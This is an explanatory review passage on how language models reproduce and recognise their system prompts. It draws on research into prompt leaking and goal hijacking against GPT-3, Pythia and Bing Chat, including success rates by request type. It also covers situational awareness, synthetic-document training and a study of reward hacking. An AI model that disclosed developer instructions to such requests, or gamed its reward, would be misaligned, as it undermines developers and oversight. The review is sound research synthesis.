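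But the evidence for this is only three successful disclosures and three failures. In the failures, the model wrote text unrelated to the prompt, yet the score still pairs the first token of the prompt with the first token of that text, the second with the second, and so on. There was no copy for the heads to link, so low scores were almost inevitable. The comparison shows that attention follows the prompt when a model copies it, but it doesn't explain why the model copied the prompt in some cases and not in others.

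It is also uncertain whether these are induction heads. Taken literally, the formula links a written token to the same token in the prompt, whereas an induction head at the written token would attend to the prompt token that comes after the match. Liang and colleagues suggest removing the heads to see whether disclosure stops, but they did not do so. Feucht and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on word lists and short texts, so their case for token heads is considerably stronger.

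### Familiar prompts and long lists of code

Liang and colleagues hypothesized that models disclose familiar prompts more readily. To test this, they measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. If a model gives each token an average probability of 0.05, as in the earlier bakery example, the perplexity is 1/0.05, or 20.

A comparison of 748 cases on two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5B, found that prompts with low perplexity tended to leak more, and those above 50 leaked relatively little. But low perplexity was not enough, because Phi-1.5B reproduced most of its prompts poorly even when it could predict them well. The general pattern fits what is known about copying, because when the prompt's next word is also the most likely word on other grounds, copying makes it more likely still.

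In a later experiment in the same work, Liang and colleagues had prompts rewritten to raise their perplexity, expecting Llama-2 to disclose them less. Average perplexity rose from about 38 to 52, but the rate of full matches also rose, from 0.37 to 0.59. Rewriting prompts to lower their perplexity to about 24 raised the rate too, to 0.67. Results varied widely between requests, so the direction of these changes matters more than the exact figures.

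They suggest that the rewritten prompts were familiar anyway because language models had written them. This may be true, but if a text can have higher perplexity and still be more familiar, perplexity does not measure what they mean by familiarity. Inserting random, unfamiliar tokens did reduce full matches to 0.14, but this could also be because a model tends to leave such tokens out when copying.

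Liang and colleagues' comparison of prose with JSON also fits the hypothesis poorly. The JSON prompts described functions that a model could call and contained web addresses and generated keys that no model could guess. For prompts of 256 to 1,024 tokens, short fragments leaked about equally often from both kinds. But full matches fell almost to zero for most of the prose prompts, while models still sometimes reproduced the JSON in full. Liang and colleagues call this counterintuitive.

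The two copying routes suggest a possible reason. A model can restate a sentence of prose in many ways, so the concept heads may cause it to change the wording. A generated key has no synonym, and only the token route can copy it.

The setup may also have helped, because Liang and colleagues introduced the JSON with a sentence and put it in quotation marks, but did neither for the prose. The quotation marks could have shown the model where to start and stop. Their measure of a full match is also relative to the shorter of the two texts, so a perfect score may not always mean a complete copy. A fairer comparison would present both kinds of prompt in the same way and count only complete copies.

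### Does noise show that repetition ignores stored knowledge?

Peng and colleagues claim that a model repeats text from its context without relying on knowledge in its weights. To try to show this, they gave a model facts such as "The capital of France is" and had it either supply the missing word (the recall task) or repeat the sentence (the repetition task). They then added random noise to the model's numerical representation of one noun, such as "France", and measured how much worse it did.

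The experiment used 100 unfinished statements from the Known Facts dataset and 100 questions from the Simple Questions dataset. The accuracy below is the average probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Dataset | Repetition, clean | Repetition, with noise | Recall, clean | Recall, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Known Facts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
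| Llama-3 | Simple Questions | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Phi-3 | Known Facts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3 | Simple Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2 | Known Facts | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2 | Simple Questions | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Noise badly damaged recall in all three models but mostly left repetition alone, and Peng and colleagues take this to confirm their claim.

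The experiment cannot support so strong a conclusion, because it scored only the first token of the repeated sentence and added noise only to later tokens. For "The capital of France is", the model got full credit for writing "The", while the noise affected "capital" or "France". A model could score perfectly and then fail to repeat either noun. "The" is also an easy guess for the first word of a sentence.

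The recall task has a different problem. Noise damages the context but not the weights, and a model cannot name a country's capital if the noise has hidden which country it is. The lower scores therefore show that recall needs the context too.

Peng and colleagues also restored the noun's clean internal state, one layer at a time. For Llama-3 on Known Facts, recall rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while repetition rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. They take the larger recovery as a sign that recall uses stored knowledge. But restoring the clean state also restores the noun itself, and repetition had lost very little, so it had little to recover.

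On Simple Questions, noise unexpectedly made Qwen-2 better at repeating the text. Peng and colleagues think the model's tendency to answer a question competed with its tendency to repeat it. Noise on a noun may have made the question harder to answer, making repetition more likely. If so, a text's content can affect whether a model starts to copy it, even if the copying would work for any text.

A stronger version of the experiment would score every token, including the damaged ones. In the bakery's prompt, a researcher could add the same amount of noise to "Hazel", which can't be guessed from the rest of the text, and to "price", which is easy to guess after "yesterday's bread at half". If the assistant still wrote "price" but got "Hazel" wrong, its weights would be helping it repeat the text.

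## Can a model disclose its instructions without having read about chatbots?

Copying works on random tokens, so it should also work on instructions that mean nothing to the model. One way to check this is to test a model trained only on text from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Public writing about chat assistants and their hidden instructions grew quickly after that date, and the model cannot have read any of it. If it still repeats its instructions on request, it can do so without having learned about system prompts from descriptions of modern assistants.

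A success here is more informative than a failure, because an old model could fail for reasons unrelated to what it had read. Old models tend to be smaller than current ones, and many had no training as assistants.

### What the Pile contains

The clearest case is a family of base models trained on the Pile, 825 GiB of English text, mostly web pages, biomedical papers and books. EleutherAI, a research group, assembled it from 22 sources. One of its web collections comes from links that people shared on Reddit up to 2020. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) described the collection in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, so the dataset contains no guides to ChatGPT and no leaked instructions from assistants of that generation.

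The Pile contains plenty of conversation. Questions and answers from Stack Exchange, film and television subtitles, chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, YouTube captions and Hacker News comments together make up about 9% of the training mix. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) explains that researchers originally collected the Ubuntu logs to help build dialogue systems with neural language models. The Pile also contains math problems written as prompts in ordinary English.

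It also doesn't exclude every mention of a chatbot or a prompt. Programmers have built conversational programs since the 1960s, and the Pile includes many computer science papers. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made prompting popular, appeared in 2020, so the Pile may also include some early discussion of prompts. The phrase "system prompt" had older meanings too, such as the symbol a computer displays when it is ready for a typed command. A test on these models can rule out knowledge of modern assistants, but not every idea that might help a model recognize instructions.

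### The Pythia experiment

Liang and colleagues tested prompt disclosure on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were all trained on the Pile and differ only in size. They are base models, so post-training could not have taught them how to answer questions about their instructions.

Plain labels marked the prompt as "Instruction", the request as "User" and the reply as "Assistant", so the bakery's three lines would come first, under "Instruction". Liang and colleagues then counted how often the continuation contained part of the prompt, using several levels of strictness. Disclosure rose with model size by every measure they plotted.

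Every model had the same training text, so the larger models' results can't come from having read more about chatbots. The larger models may copy more accurately, respond better to requests, or have learned more from the same documents. The trend with model size alone therefore does not show that copying improved.

The disclosed text probably didn't come from memorized training data. The full test collection has 961 prompts. Of these, 233 came from custom versions of ChatGPT, 153 were role-play prompts that people used on ChatGPT, and 243 came from a set of prompts for language tasks published in 2023. These 629 prompts almost certainly weren't in the Pile. The other 332 are descriptions of software services and could in principle have been in it.

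But some apparent disclosures may not have been responses to the request. A base model continues documents, and one that begins with an instruction and an exchange could plausibly continue with another instruction and exchange in the same format. The model might write "Instruction" again and then copy the text that followed that label the first time. Liang and colleagues' measures would count this as disclosure even if the user's request had no effect on the output. One could check by asking an unrelated question and counting how often the model still output the prompt.

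Another problem with the loosest measure is that it requires only three matching tokens in a row, so a continuation about a bakery's opening hours could meet it by accident. When Liang and colleagues directly asked Phi-1.5B, a small model they tested separately, for the instructions, it matched three tokens in a row in 33% of cases but 12 in only 1%.

### Asking for instructions and asking for repetition

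Liang and colleagues used two sets of 11 requests, one asking the model to share its instructions and the other asking it to repeat them. Requests to repeat worked better on average with the larger Pythia models, but the difference was small compared with that in some chat models. Llama-2-7B-chat, for instance, reproduced the whole prompt in 2% of cases when asked to share it and 37% when asked to repeat it.

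Liang and colleagues suggest that the gap is small in Pythia because those models were not trained to follow instructions, and that newer chat models learned in post-training to protect their prompts from direct questions. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 fits this account, with rates of 54% and 56% for the two sets. If they are right, the gap in Llama-2 comes more from refusing to disclose the text than from failing to find or recognize it.

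Every request in both sets used the word "instructions", so this is not a comparison between requests that name the prompt and requests that don't. Ten of the direct requests also offered "system prompts" as an alternative name.

The prompt was labeled "Instruction", so a request for "instructions" nearly repeated the label. A Pythia model could have found the text by matching the two words, with little understanding of either. A researcher could test this by changing the label to a neutral word such as "Text" and checking whether the model disclosed the prompt less often. They could also check whether disclosure fell further when the request used only a term the model was unlikely to know.

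### Prompt leaking in GPT-3

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which studied disclosure in GPT-3, was released thirteen days before ChatGPT. In applications built on GPT-3 at the time, a developer often wrote an instruction, such as one to correct the grammar of a sentence, and the software added the user's text after it. The two formed a single passage with no role tags. A leak from such an application cannot depend on role tags, although the position and style of the instruction could still help the model find it.

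Perez and Ribeiro took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and built a framework, PromptInject, that assembled hostile requests from interchangeable parts. The requests were meant to make the model write either a phrase of the attacker's choice (goal hijacking) or the developer's prompt (prompt leaking).

The success rate of prompt leaking depended heavily on the kind of request. A plain demand for the prompt text succeeded in 2.9% of attempts, while two kinds of request that treated the text as material for a routine language task succeeded in 12.1% and 23.6%. GPT-3 had the same text in its context each time, so the kind of request affected whether it started copying, and the low rate for the plain demand does not show that it was unable to copy.

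Goal hijacking reached a success rate of 58.6% with the most vulnerable version of GPT-3, more than twice the best rate for leaking. The gap is unsurprising because a hijacking request contains the exact phrase the model has to write. To leak a prompt, the model must also find an earlier passage and start at the right place.

### A second set of tests

Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen ran tests with the same framework in 2022 and published the results in 2025 in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*. They also used 35 application prompts and added models from other developers, including Google's T5 and Meta's OPT. Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci are versions of GPT-3, and Davinci is the largest.

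| Model | Goal hijacking | Prompt leaking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7.85% | 4.28% |
| T5 | 8.57% | 2.86% |
| OPT | 45.71% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 26% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 24.28% | 0% |

Sandoval and colleagues say they reproduced Perez and Ribeiro's results, but these leak rates are far lower than the earlier study's best figure of 23.6%. Differences in the requests or in the version of GPT-3 may explain this. Sandoval and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but their data don't show this for leaking. Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, leaked nothing, while GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, leaked most often. The rates are too close to one prompt in 35 for the table to confirm or refute the increase in leaking with model size that Liang and colleagues found in Pythia.

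GPT-2 dates from 2019, before GPT-3 made prompting popular, so a leak from it would be good evidence that a model can disclose instructions after reading almost nothing about them. However, some of GPT-2's few recorded successes could be passages that resembled the prompt for other reasons. Sandoval and colleagues observed that GPT-2 tended to write something related to a hostile request instead of following it. They counted a leak when the output was similar enough to the original prompt, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

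Their attempt at a defense gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. They trained Ada further on examples in which special tags surrounded the user's text and the correct answer ignored any instructions inside the tags. Goal hijacking fell from 26% to zero, but prompt leaking stayed at 2.86%, or one prompt in 35. If the model had stopped obeying instructions from users, the remaining leak may not have been obedience either. Ada might have repeated the prompt as part of an ordinary continuation, much as a Pythia model might start a new record. The training may also have stopped one kind of request more effectively than the other, and one leaked prompt is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

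### What the requests and replies called the text

These scores all compare the output with the original prompt, so a model gets full credit for reproducing the right words no matter what it calls them, if anything. Only individual examples show what the text was called in the requests and replies.

In September 2022, Willison got GPT-3 to leak the prompt of a small translation application. His request referred to the text both by its position above the request and by name, as instructions and as a prompt. GPT-3 began to repeat the developer's instruction without labeling it, so the reply doesn't show whether the model used the position, the name or both.

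The title of Perez and Ribeiro's paper likewise combines a position ("previous") with a kind ("prompt"). AE Studio's later web page about the work says that these attacks extract an application's "system prompt", but the 2022 abstract refers only to "prompt leaking". The experiment shows only that GPT-3 sometimes wrote out its prompt, though someone who reads the later page first could easily think that GPT-3 had recognized the text as a system prompt.

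The best-known early disclosure is less useful as a test of old models because the assistant had already been through chat training. In February 2023, Kevin Liu, then a student at Stanford University, posted screenshots of Microsoft's new Bing Chat disclosing instructions that gave its code name as Sydney. Liu had referred to the text by its position and called it a document. Bing Chat replied that its instructions were confidential, then quoted their opening line, also calling the text a "document".

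This reply shows that a model can locate text in its context without working out what to call it. The request told Bing Chat where to look and supplied a noun, and the reply used both. Bing Chat may have treated the "instructions" and the "document" as separate things, since it protected one and quoted from the other. Or it may have recognized the text and disclosed it anyway. Asking what kind of text the quoted line was, without suggesting a name, would have been a better test of recognition.

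### A more general concept of instructions

The evidence from Pythia and GPT-3 strongly suggests that a model doesn't need to read about modern chat assistants before it can reproduce a prompt. These models may still have had some concept of what they were repeating.

People wrote instructions long before they wrote system prompts. Exam papers include instructions such as "answer three questions", recipes include steps such as "preheat the oven", and managers email staff about what to say to customers. Gao and colleagues included Stack Exchange partly because they hoped it would help models answer questions, and many of its pages contain instructions. A model could learn from such documents that instructions tend to come first, use the imperative and apply to the work that follows.

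A model that had never read about chatbots could still do more than copy text from its context. Given the label "Instruction" and an order to offer yesterday's bread at half price, it might treat the order as something whoever writes the reply must follow. It would then have a working idea of an instruction but no concept of a system prompt, which the user normally can't see.

Old documents contain partial parallels to this arrangement too. In a play script, the stage directions guide the actors, but the audience doesn't hear them. A model trained on enough scripts might tend to keep its opening directions out of the dialogue, even if it had never read about chatbots.

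One way to distinguish a general concept from label matching would be to give a Pythia model two passages, the bakery's instructions and its old leaflet, both labelled "Text". If the model reliably picked out the instructions when asked what the assistant must do, it would be using their content. The order of the passages would have to vary, because otherwise the model could succeed by always choosing the first one.

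### Old reading and new chat training

When a base model answers a question about naming incorrectly, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may be continuing the conversation with another question or giving an answer that suits a fictional character. A better subject would be a model trained on old text, with enough chat training to answer directly.

A researcher could start with one of the models trained on the Pile that Biderman and colleagues list, such as GPT-J or GPT-NeoX, and train it further on conversations. But the conversations could easily bring back the knowledge that the experiment is meant to exclude. If a modern assistant wrote them, some might mention being a language model or having instructions. To avoid this, people could write the conversations by hand, with directions at the top of each one and no discussion of those directions.

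Training a new model on recent text, with writing about AI filtered out, would keep its general knowledge up to date. The filter would need to remove more than articles containing the word "chatbot", because even a few lines of code that call a language model may label the developer's instructions "system".

In either experiment, the assistant could answer correctly without using the words "system prompt". If it called the bakery's three lines "the shop's orders to me" and distinguished them from similar text in a customer's leaflet, it would have identified them in the sense used here.

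## Where does a model learn what a system prompt is?

Models trained on the Pile had little chance to learn the modern meaning of "system prompt", but today's assistants can usually explain it. They could have learned it in pretraining, from manuals, articles and published prompts, or in post-training, from conversations formatted like those they later have with users. To identify its own system prompt, an assistant also has to connect what it has learned to the text in its context.

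### System prompts in public text

Real system prompts are easy to find online. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, took examples from Anthropic's release notes, xAI's public repository, Microsoft's documentation and community collections of leaked prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) merged four repositories and counted 407 prompts from 62 vendors.

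Word-for-word copying in that corpus occurred mostly among a small group of coding agents, but prompts could have very similar structures without sharing any text. A model trained on enough of them could learn that they name the assistant, list its tools, and specify how it should format its answers and what it should refuse. The model might then recognize the bakery's prompt by its form, even though nobody had published it.

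Complete prompts must still be a tiny part of a model's training data. If those 407 prompts averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 2 million tokens. Dolma v1.7, an open pretraining corpus, has about 2.6 trillion tokens, more than a million times as many. Copies of the prompts would raise their share, and explanations add to the total amount of text about system prompts. UCSF's web page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, for example, describes OpenAI's ranking of instructions and mentions leaked ones.

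*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used a blocklist to filter writing about AI out of a large web corpus, and the list flagged 9.30% of the data. This is a rough upper limit on the share of text about system prompts, because the list covered AI in general as well as hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Writing about chatbots is probably a much smaller share, and writing about system prompts smaller still.

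### Counting phrases in open datasets

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, made a more direct measurement by searching for phrases that assistants use about themselves. She searched the Pile, Dolma, and two post-training datasets of the kind that shaped OLMo 2, an open family of models. One post-training dataset contains example conversations with good replies, and the other contains pairs of replies with the better one marked. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

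| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Example conversations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664.1 | 4,907.2 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837.4 | 2,750.0 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 507.7 | 757.6 |
| "I don't have time" | 225.9 | 366.4 | 105.8 | 164.8 |

"As an AI language model" is about 9,500 times as frequent in the example conversations as in Dolma. The absolute counts are much closer, roughly 1,740 in the conversations and 730 in Dolma, because the conversations contain only about 0.65 billion tokens. If post-training changes a model's descriptions of itself, the number of occurrences is therefore a poor explanation. More likely reasons are that the phrase is so concentrated in the conversations, that it appears in the assistant's own replies, and that the model is trained on those replies last.

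Descriptions of talking machines, such as "the chatbot said", appear at similar rates in the Pile and the newer Dolma corpus. Šekrst found 138 such phrases in the Pile and 1,415 in Dolma, or about 0.4 and 0.5 per billion tokens.

Her table does not include "system prompt". Anyone could look the term up in the same public index of the two pretraining corpora, but they would have to separate its current meaning from the older one and also count other names for the same thing, such as "developer message" and "custom instructions".

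### Writing about a chatbot and answering as one

Šekrst also tested whether models apply such text to themselves. She had 32 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, saved at different points in pretraining, continue questions, stories and quotations about inner life. Dolma contains assistant transcripts, so she expected the model to start answering as an AI as it trained on more of them. It did so early on, but only rarely, and the rate stopped rising long before the end of the four trillion training tokens.

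The base model wrote about AI systems in the third person in 29% of its continuations. It seldom wrote as an AI system, and 74% of the cases where it did came from a prompt that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. The number of first-person continuations for every hundred in the third person rose from about six at the end of pretraining to 195 after post-training.

This suggests that pretraining teaches a model how chatbots talk, while post-training makes it answer as the chatbot. The same may be true of system prompts. A base model could write a convincing scene in which a chatbot quotes its system prompt, without treating the top of its own context as a system prompt. An assistant with the same knowledge would answer as the chatbot and treat that text as its own system prompt.

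The link also depended on the format. When Šekrst removed the chat template and gave the post-trained models plain text, first-person references to being an AI fell from 31–34% of continuations to 5–7%. Most of what they had learned in post-training about being an assistant appeared only when the format marked the speaker as an assistant. The models she tested were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, so a much larger base model might learn more of the link without post-training.

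### What post-training can teach about the system message

Many post-training examples consist of a system message, a question and a good reply. Developers commonly "mask" everything except the reply, so the model learns to use the system message but is not directly trained to predict its text. To learn to quote or describe its instructions, the model needs examples in which the reply does so.

A model can also learn that the source of an instruction matters. Under the first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in Willison (2024), *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, developers' messages were to take precedence over users' messages when the two conflicted. In the same year, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to do this with examples in which instructions of different rank conflict. If the order to keep quiet about half-price bread comes from the bakery in one example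 and from a customer in another, and the right reply depends on who gave it, the model has to learn to treat the two messages differently, but it doesn't have to learn what they are called.

The role names have changed. The May 2024 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) reserved the role "platform" for OpenAI's own messages and gave application developers the role "developer", "formerly 'system'". In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, "system" is one of the levels of rules that neither users nor developers can override. If a model learned the word from documents of different years, some of them would have described the system message as the developer's and others as outranking the developer.

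### Which documents are in the training data?

A model has not necessarily learned from a public document that describes how it should behave. The Model Spec began as a set of guidelines for training with human feedback, and Willison noted in 2024 that OpenAI might later use it to train models directly. People can judge a model's replies against guidelines that the model never reads. A model trained this way might reliably follow the Model Spec's rule about keeping the wording of its system prompt private without being able to state that rule.

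Part of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's own conduct. OpenAI promises users of products such as ChatGPT that it will be transparent about the important rules behind its models' behavior, including when it makes significant changes through system messages. It can honor this promise and still ask the model to keep the exact text private, but the promise includes no instructions for the model about what to say in a conversation.

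The evidence is firmer for Anthropic's document because the company confirmed that it used the text Weiss extracted about Claude's values in training. Willison reports that the version Anthropic published in January 2026 is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is written primarily for Claude and covers the company's mainline, general-access models. However, it states Anthropic's intentions, and the company says it will report in its system cards where Claude's behavior departs from them.

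Knowing that a text was in a model's training data helps us judge what the model recites, but it doesn't establish which rules the model follows. Other developers may have trained their models on Anthropic's constitution, because Anthropic released it under a license that lets anyone use it. Those models might be able to recite parts of it without applying any of it to themselves.

### Self-locating knowledge

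Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness helps describe this gap. They call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how people develop models of its kind and can recognize which stage of development it is in (such as testing or deployment). This knowledge must also be self-locating, meaning that the model applies it to itself. In their example, Brad Pitt has amnesia and at first fails to apply what he knows about Brad Pitt to himself.

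For system prompts, the equivalent conditions would be that the model knows what system prompts are, can recognize which part of its context is one, and behaves accordingly. Berglund and colleagues also offer a formal version, in which a model M knows a proposition φ if

> M(x) = "Yes" for every input x that means "Is φ true?"

In the bakery example, φ could be "The line about Mondays is part of my system prompt." To meet the definition, the assistant would have to agree with φ whether the customer asked about its "system prompt", its "instructions from the shop" or "the rules you started with". Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that real models will answer some phrasings incorrectly. The definition also needs a counterpart for false statements, because otherwise an assistant that says yes to everything would pass.

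Their formal condition for self-location is about behavior. If what the model knows about itself implies that ŷ is the highest-reward output for the input x, the model must produce ŷ. Suppose that a developer trains an assistant to deny having instructions. If the denial earns the highest reward, this condition requires the assistant to give it, but the same answer makes the assistant fail the definition of knowing that it has instructions. A researcher therefore needs questions for which the training does not favor a false answer.

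In 2023, Berglund and colleagues judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness, while the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT appeared to have much more. Among other ideas, they speculated that a base model could come to locate itself because using papers on how people collected and filtered its training text could help it predict that text slightly better. Šekrst's flat curve shows no sign of this in a small model.

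### Seven fictitious chatbots

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description by inventing seven chatbots, each with its own task. They trained base models further on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots doing their tasks. They then asked the models how a particular chatbot would respond to a question. The prompt did not mention the chatbot's task, so the model had to recall it from training. It also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

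This failed at first. When they trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, it scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training. They attribute the difference to errors in the automatic grading.

They then had ChatGPT rewrite each sentence in 300 ways. For example, "The Pangolin AI replies in German" became "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". After training on these, the largest GPT-3 scored 17%. In a comparison that held the total amount of training text fixed, the model scored clearly higher than it did untrained with as little as 10% paraphrases, but stayed near zero with pure repetition. Varied wording seems to have taught the model something it could use, beyond the sentence itself.

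Average accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families when the training also included demonstrations by three other chatbots, but there were large differences between tasks. The table compares the largest and smallest GPT-3 models under these conditions for one question format.

| Chatbot | Task in the description | Davinci (largest) | Ada (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 1.0 | 0.6 |
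| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Narwhal | Name the sentiment of the text | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in the text | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The smallest model did well only at repeating a fixed phrase. "I can't share my system prompt" is also a fixed phrase, so a model may be able to say it without knowing what a system prompt is. The smallest models recalled the descriptions about as well as the larger ones but were worse at acting on them, so a model that defines "system prompt" correctly may still be unable to use the definition.

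The example with two separate facts, that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, was harder still. The best model averaged 9%, and nearly all the successes came from the German task. With one format, GPT-3 answered most of the questions in German, which would be very hard to explain unless it had combined the two facts. Success varied widely with the format. Smaller models also did worse when the instructions were in the context, so not all of the improvement with size came from better use of training text.

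To identify its own system prompt, an assistant has to make a similar chain of inferences, combining "chatbots have system prompts" with "I am a chatbot" and applying the result to a particular text. Berglund and colleagues' scores should not be read as an estimate of how well a current model can do this, because its training data describes chatbots in far more than 300 ways, post-training gives it many examples, and it is much larger than GPT-3.

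### Names that work in one direction

Berglund and colleagues found another limitation relevant to the difference between locating and naming. After training on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model did not become more likely to complete "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called" with Smith's name.

Locating a system prompt means starting from the name and finding the text it refers to, while naming is the reverse. A model that had only read sentences of the form "A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer" might be able to do one but not the other. Real documents put the name and the description in either order, so current models have probably learned both directions. The finding is still a reason to test locating and naming separately.

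### A description that shapes later training

Pretraining and post-training can also work together. Berglund and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model by reinforcement learning, which scores the answers a model tries and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They asked the model how Pangolin would review various films. A positive review received up to one point, and answering in German added ten, although the requests didn't mention German.

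Models trained on text saying that Pangolin speaks German soon learned to get the bonus for answering in German. After 500 training steps, 88% of their answers were in German. Models trained on almost the same text, but without the sentences about Pangolin, never learned to get the bonus. By the end, the models rewarded for German also tended to use it when the question named other chatbots, contrary to the descriptions.

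Earlier reading could help in the same way when a model is trained to handle a system prompt. A model that has read that assistants keep their instructions private is more likely to try withholding them during training, and the reward then makes this a habit. The habit may later extend to cases that the description doesn't cover. For instance, the bakery's assistant might refuse to give the bakery's opening hours because they come from its system prompt.

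### Training on synthetic documents

Since 2025, researchers have extended this method with synthetic document finetuning. They have a language model write many articles, textbook passages and other documents that take some claim for granted, then train a second model on them. This is a close test of whether description alone can change behavior.

Tice and colleagues did this at the largest scale, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the writing about AI in the training data. For some models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved well. The researchers then described similar situations to each base model and asked it to choose, as an AI assistant, between an acceptable option and a harmful one. The model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model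 trained on documents about well-behaved AI. In situations the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

The documents were about AI systems in general, and the models applied them when told that they were an AI assistant. This is good evidence that training on text about AI can influence how a model behaves as an AI assistant. It is weaker evidence of self-location, because the prompt told the model that it was one. Part of the effect remained after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the rates were 34% and 9%.

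Negative documents had less effect. They raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% in the situations they covered and made no difference in others. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary data, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that models adopt the behavior their training data describes.

Tice and colleagues also trained and released a model using data from which the blocklist had removed most writing about AI. That model could help test whether an assistant needs to have read about chatbots to identify its system prompt. Its post-training could undermine the test, because some of the 2.15 million conversations used may mention instructions or system prompts. The blocklist also left basic knowledge of AI in place.

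*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such training worked best when the documents agreed with each other and clearly reinforced the claim, while realism mattered much less. Swapping invented institutions for famous ones, or removing signs of credibility, made little difference. By contrast, Berglund and colleagues found in another experiment that models learned to repeat the claims of the more reliable of two news sources. Their training data contained evidence of which source was usually right, which may explain the difference. Either way, a model should easily learn an account of system prompts that thousands of documents repeat, even if most of those documents are informal.

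Learned claims also seem to be more robust than claims in the context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared two ways of making models believe false facts. The first aimed to teach a model to believe whatever facts appeared in its system message, by putting a false fact there and training the model on documents that assumed it was true. The second trained 25 models on 10,000 documents each, with one fact per model and nothing in the system message. The first method worked better than stating the fact to an untrained model, but a user could argue the model out of the belief over several turns more easily than with the second method. By analogy, a customer might find it easier to talk the bakery's assistant out of a claim that appears only in its system prompt than out of what it learned in training about the purpose of system prompts.

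### What a model says and what it does

Training on descriptions can change a model's statements more than its behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Models that learn to do this sometimes also begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny added documents to a model's training that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping the model would then learn to reward hack without misbehaving more broadly.

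The models did speak well of reward hacking and approve of their own cheating, but the broader misbehavior appeared anyway. Explicitly telling them during the later training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the misbehavior. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer a model predictably when they introduce a new association but do not easily override an existing one. The modern meaning of "system prompt" was new to models at some point, so descriptions may have been enough to teach it. Changing how a model treats the instructions it already recognizes would probably be harder.

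*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a model believes a fact just because it was trained on synthetic documents that state it. The model may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. To find out, researchers need the same tests they would use on any other model.

None of these experiments taught a model about system prompts, but a future experiment could. A researcher could train a model on thousands of varied documents about a fictitious company whose assistants call their opening instructions "the ledger" and may share only the lines about prices. She would then tell the model that it worked for this company, give it the bakery's prompt, and ask for the ledger. If it gave only the line about half-price bread, it would be applying a learned description to its own context, since neither the role tags nor ordinary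 post-training could have supplied the name or the rule.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

The best-known test of what models know about themselves is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes SAD as testing whether models know facts about themselves, such as their training data and limitations. SAD also tests whether they can recognize text they wrote, identify the setting they are in, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what they are.

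Laine and colleagues found that chat models did better than their base models on SAD, but not on tests of general knowledge. This fits Šekrst's results, since post-training seems to have improved what the models said about themselves more than what they knew about the world. The comparison cannot show whether the chat models had gained self-locating knowledge or had only learned suitable answers.

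Most of SAD is only indirectly relevant to system prompts. A model could know about its training data and limitations without being able to pick its instructions out of the context. Recognizing its own writing is closer because it involves sorting text by author, but the model has to identify its own text, not the developer's. The most relevant tasks give instructions that depend on self-knowledge, so the model must act on what it knows about itself. In the bakery example, an equivalent instruction would be "If the line about Mondays came from your developer, answer in French."

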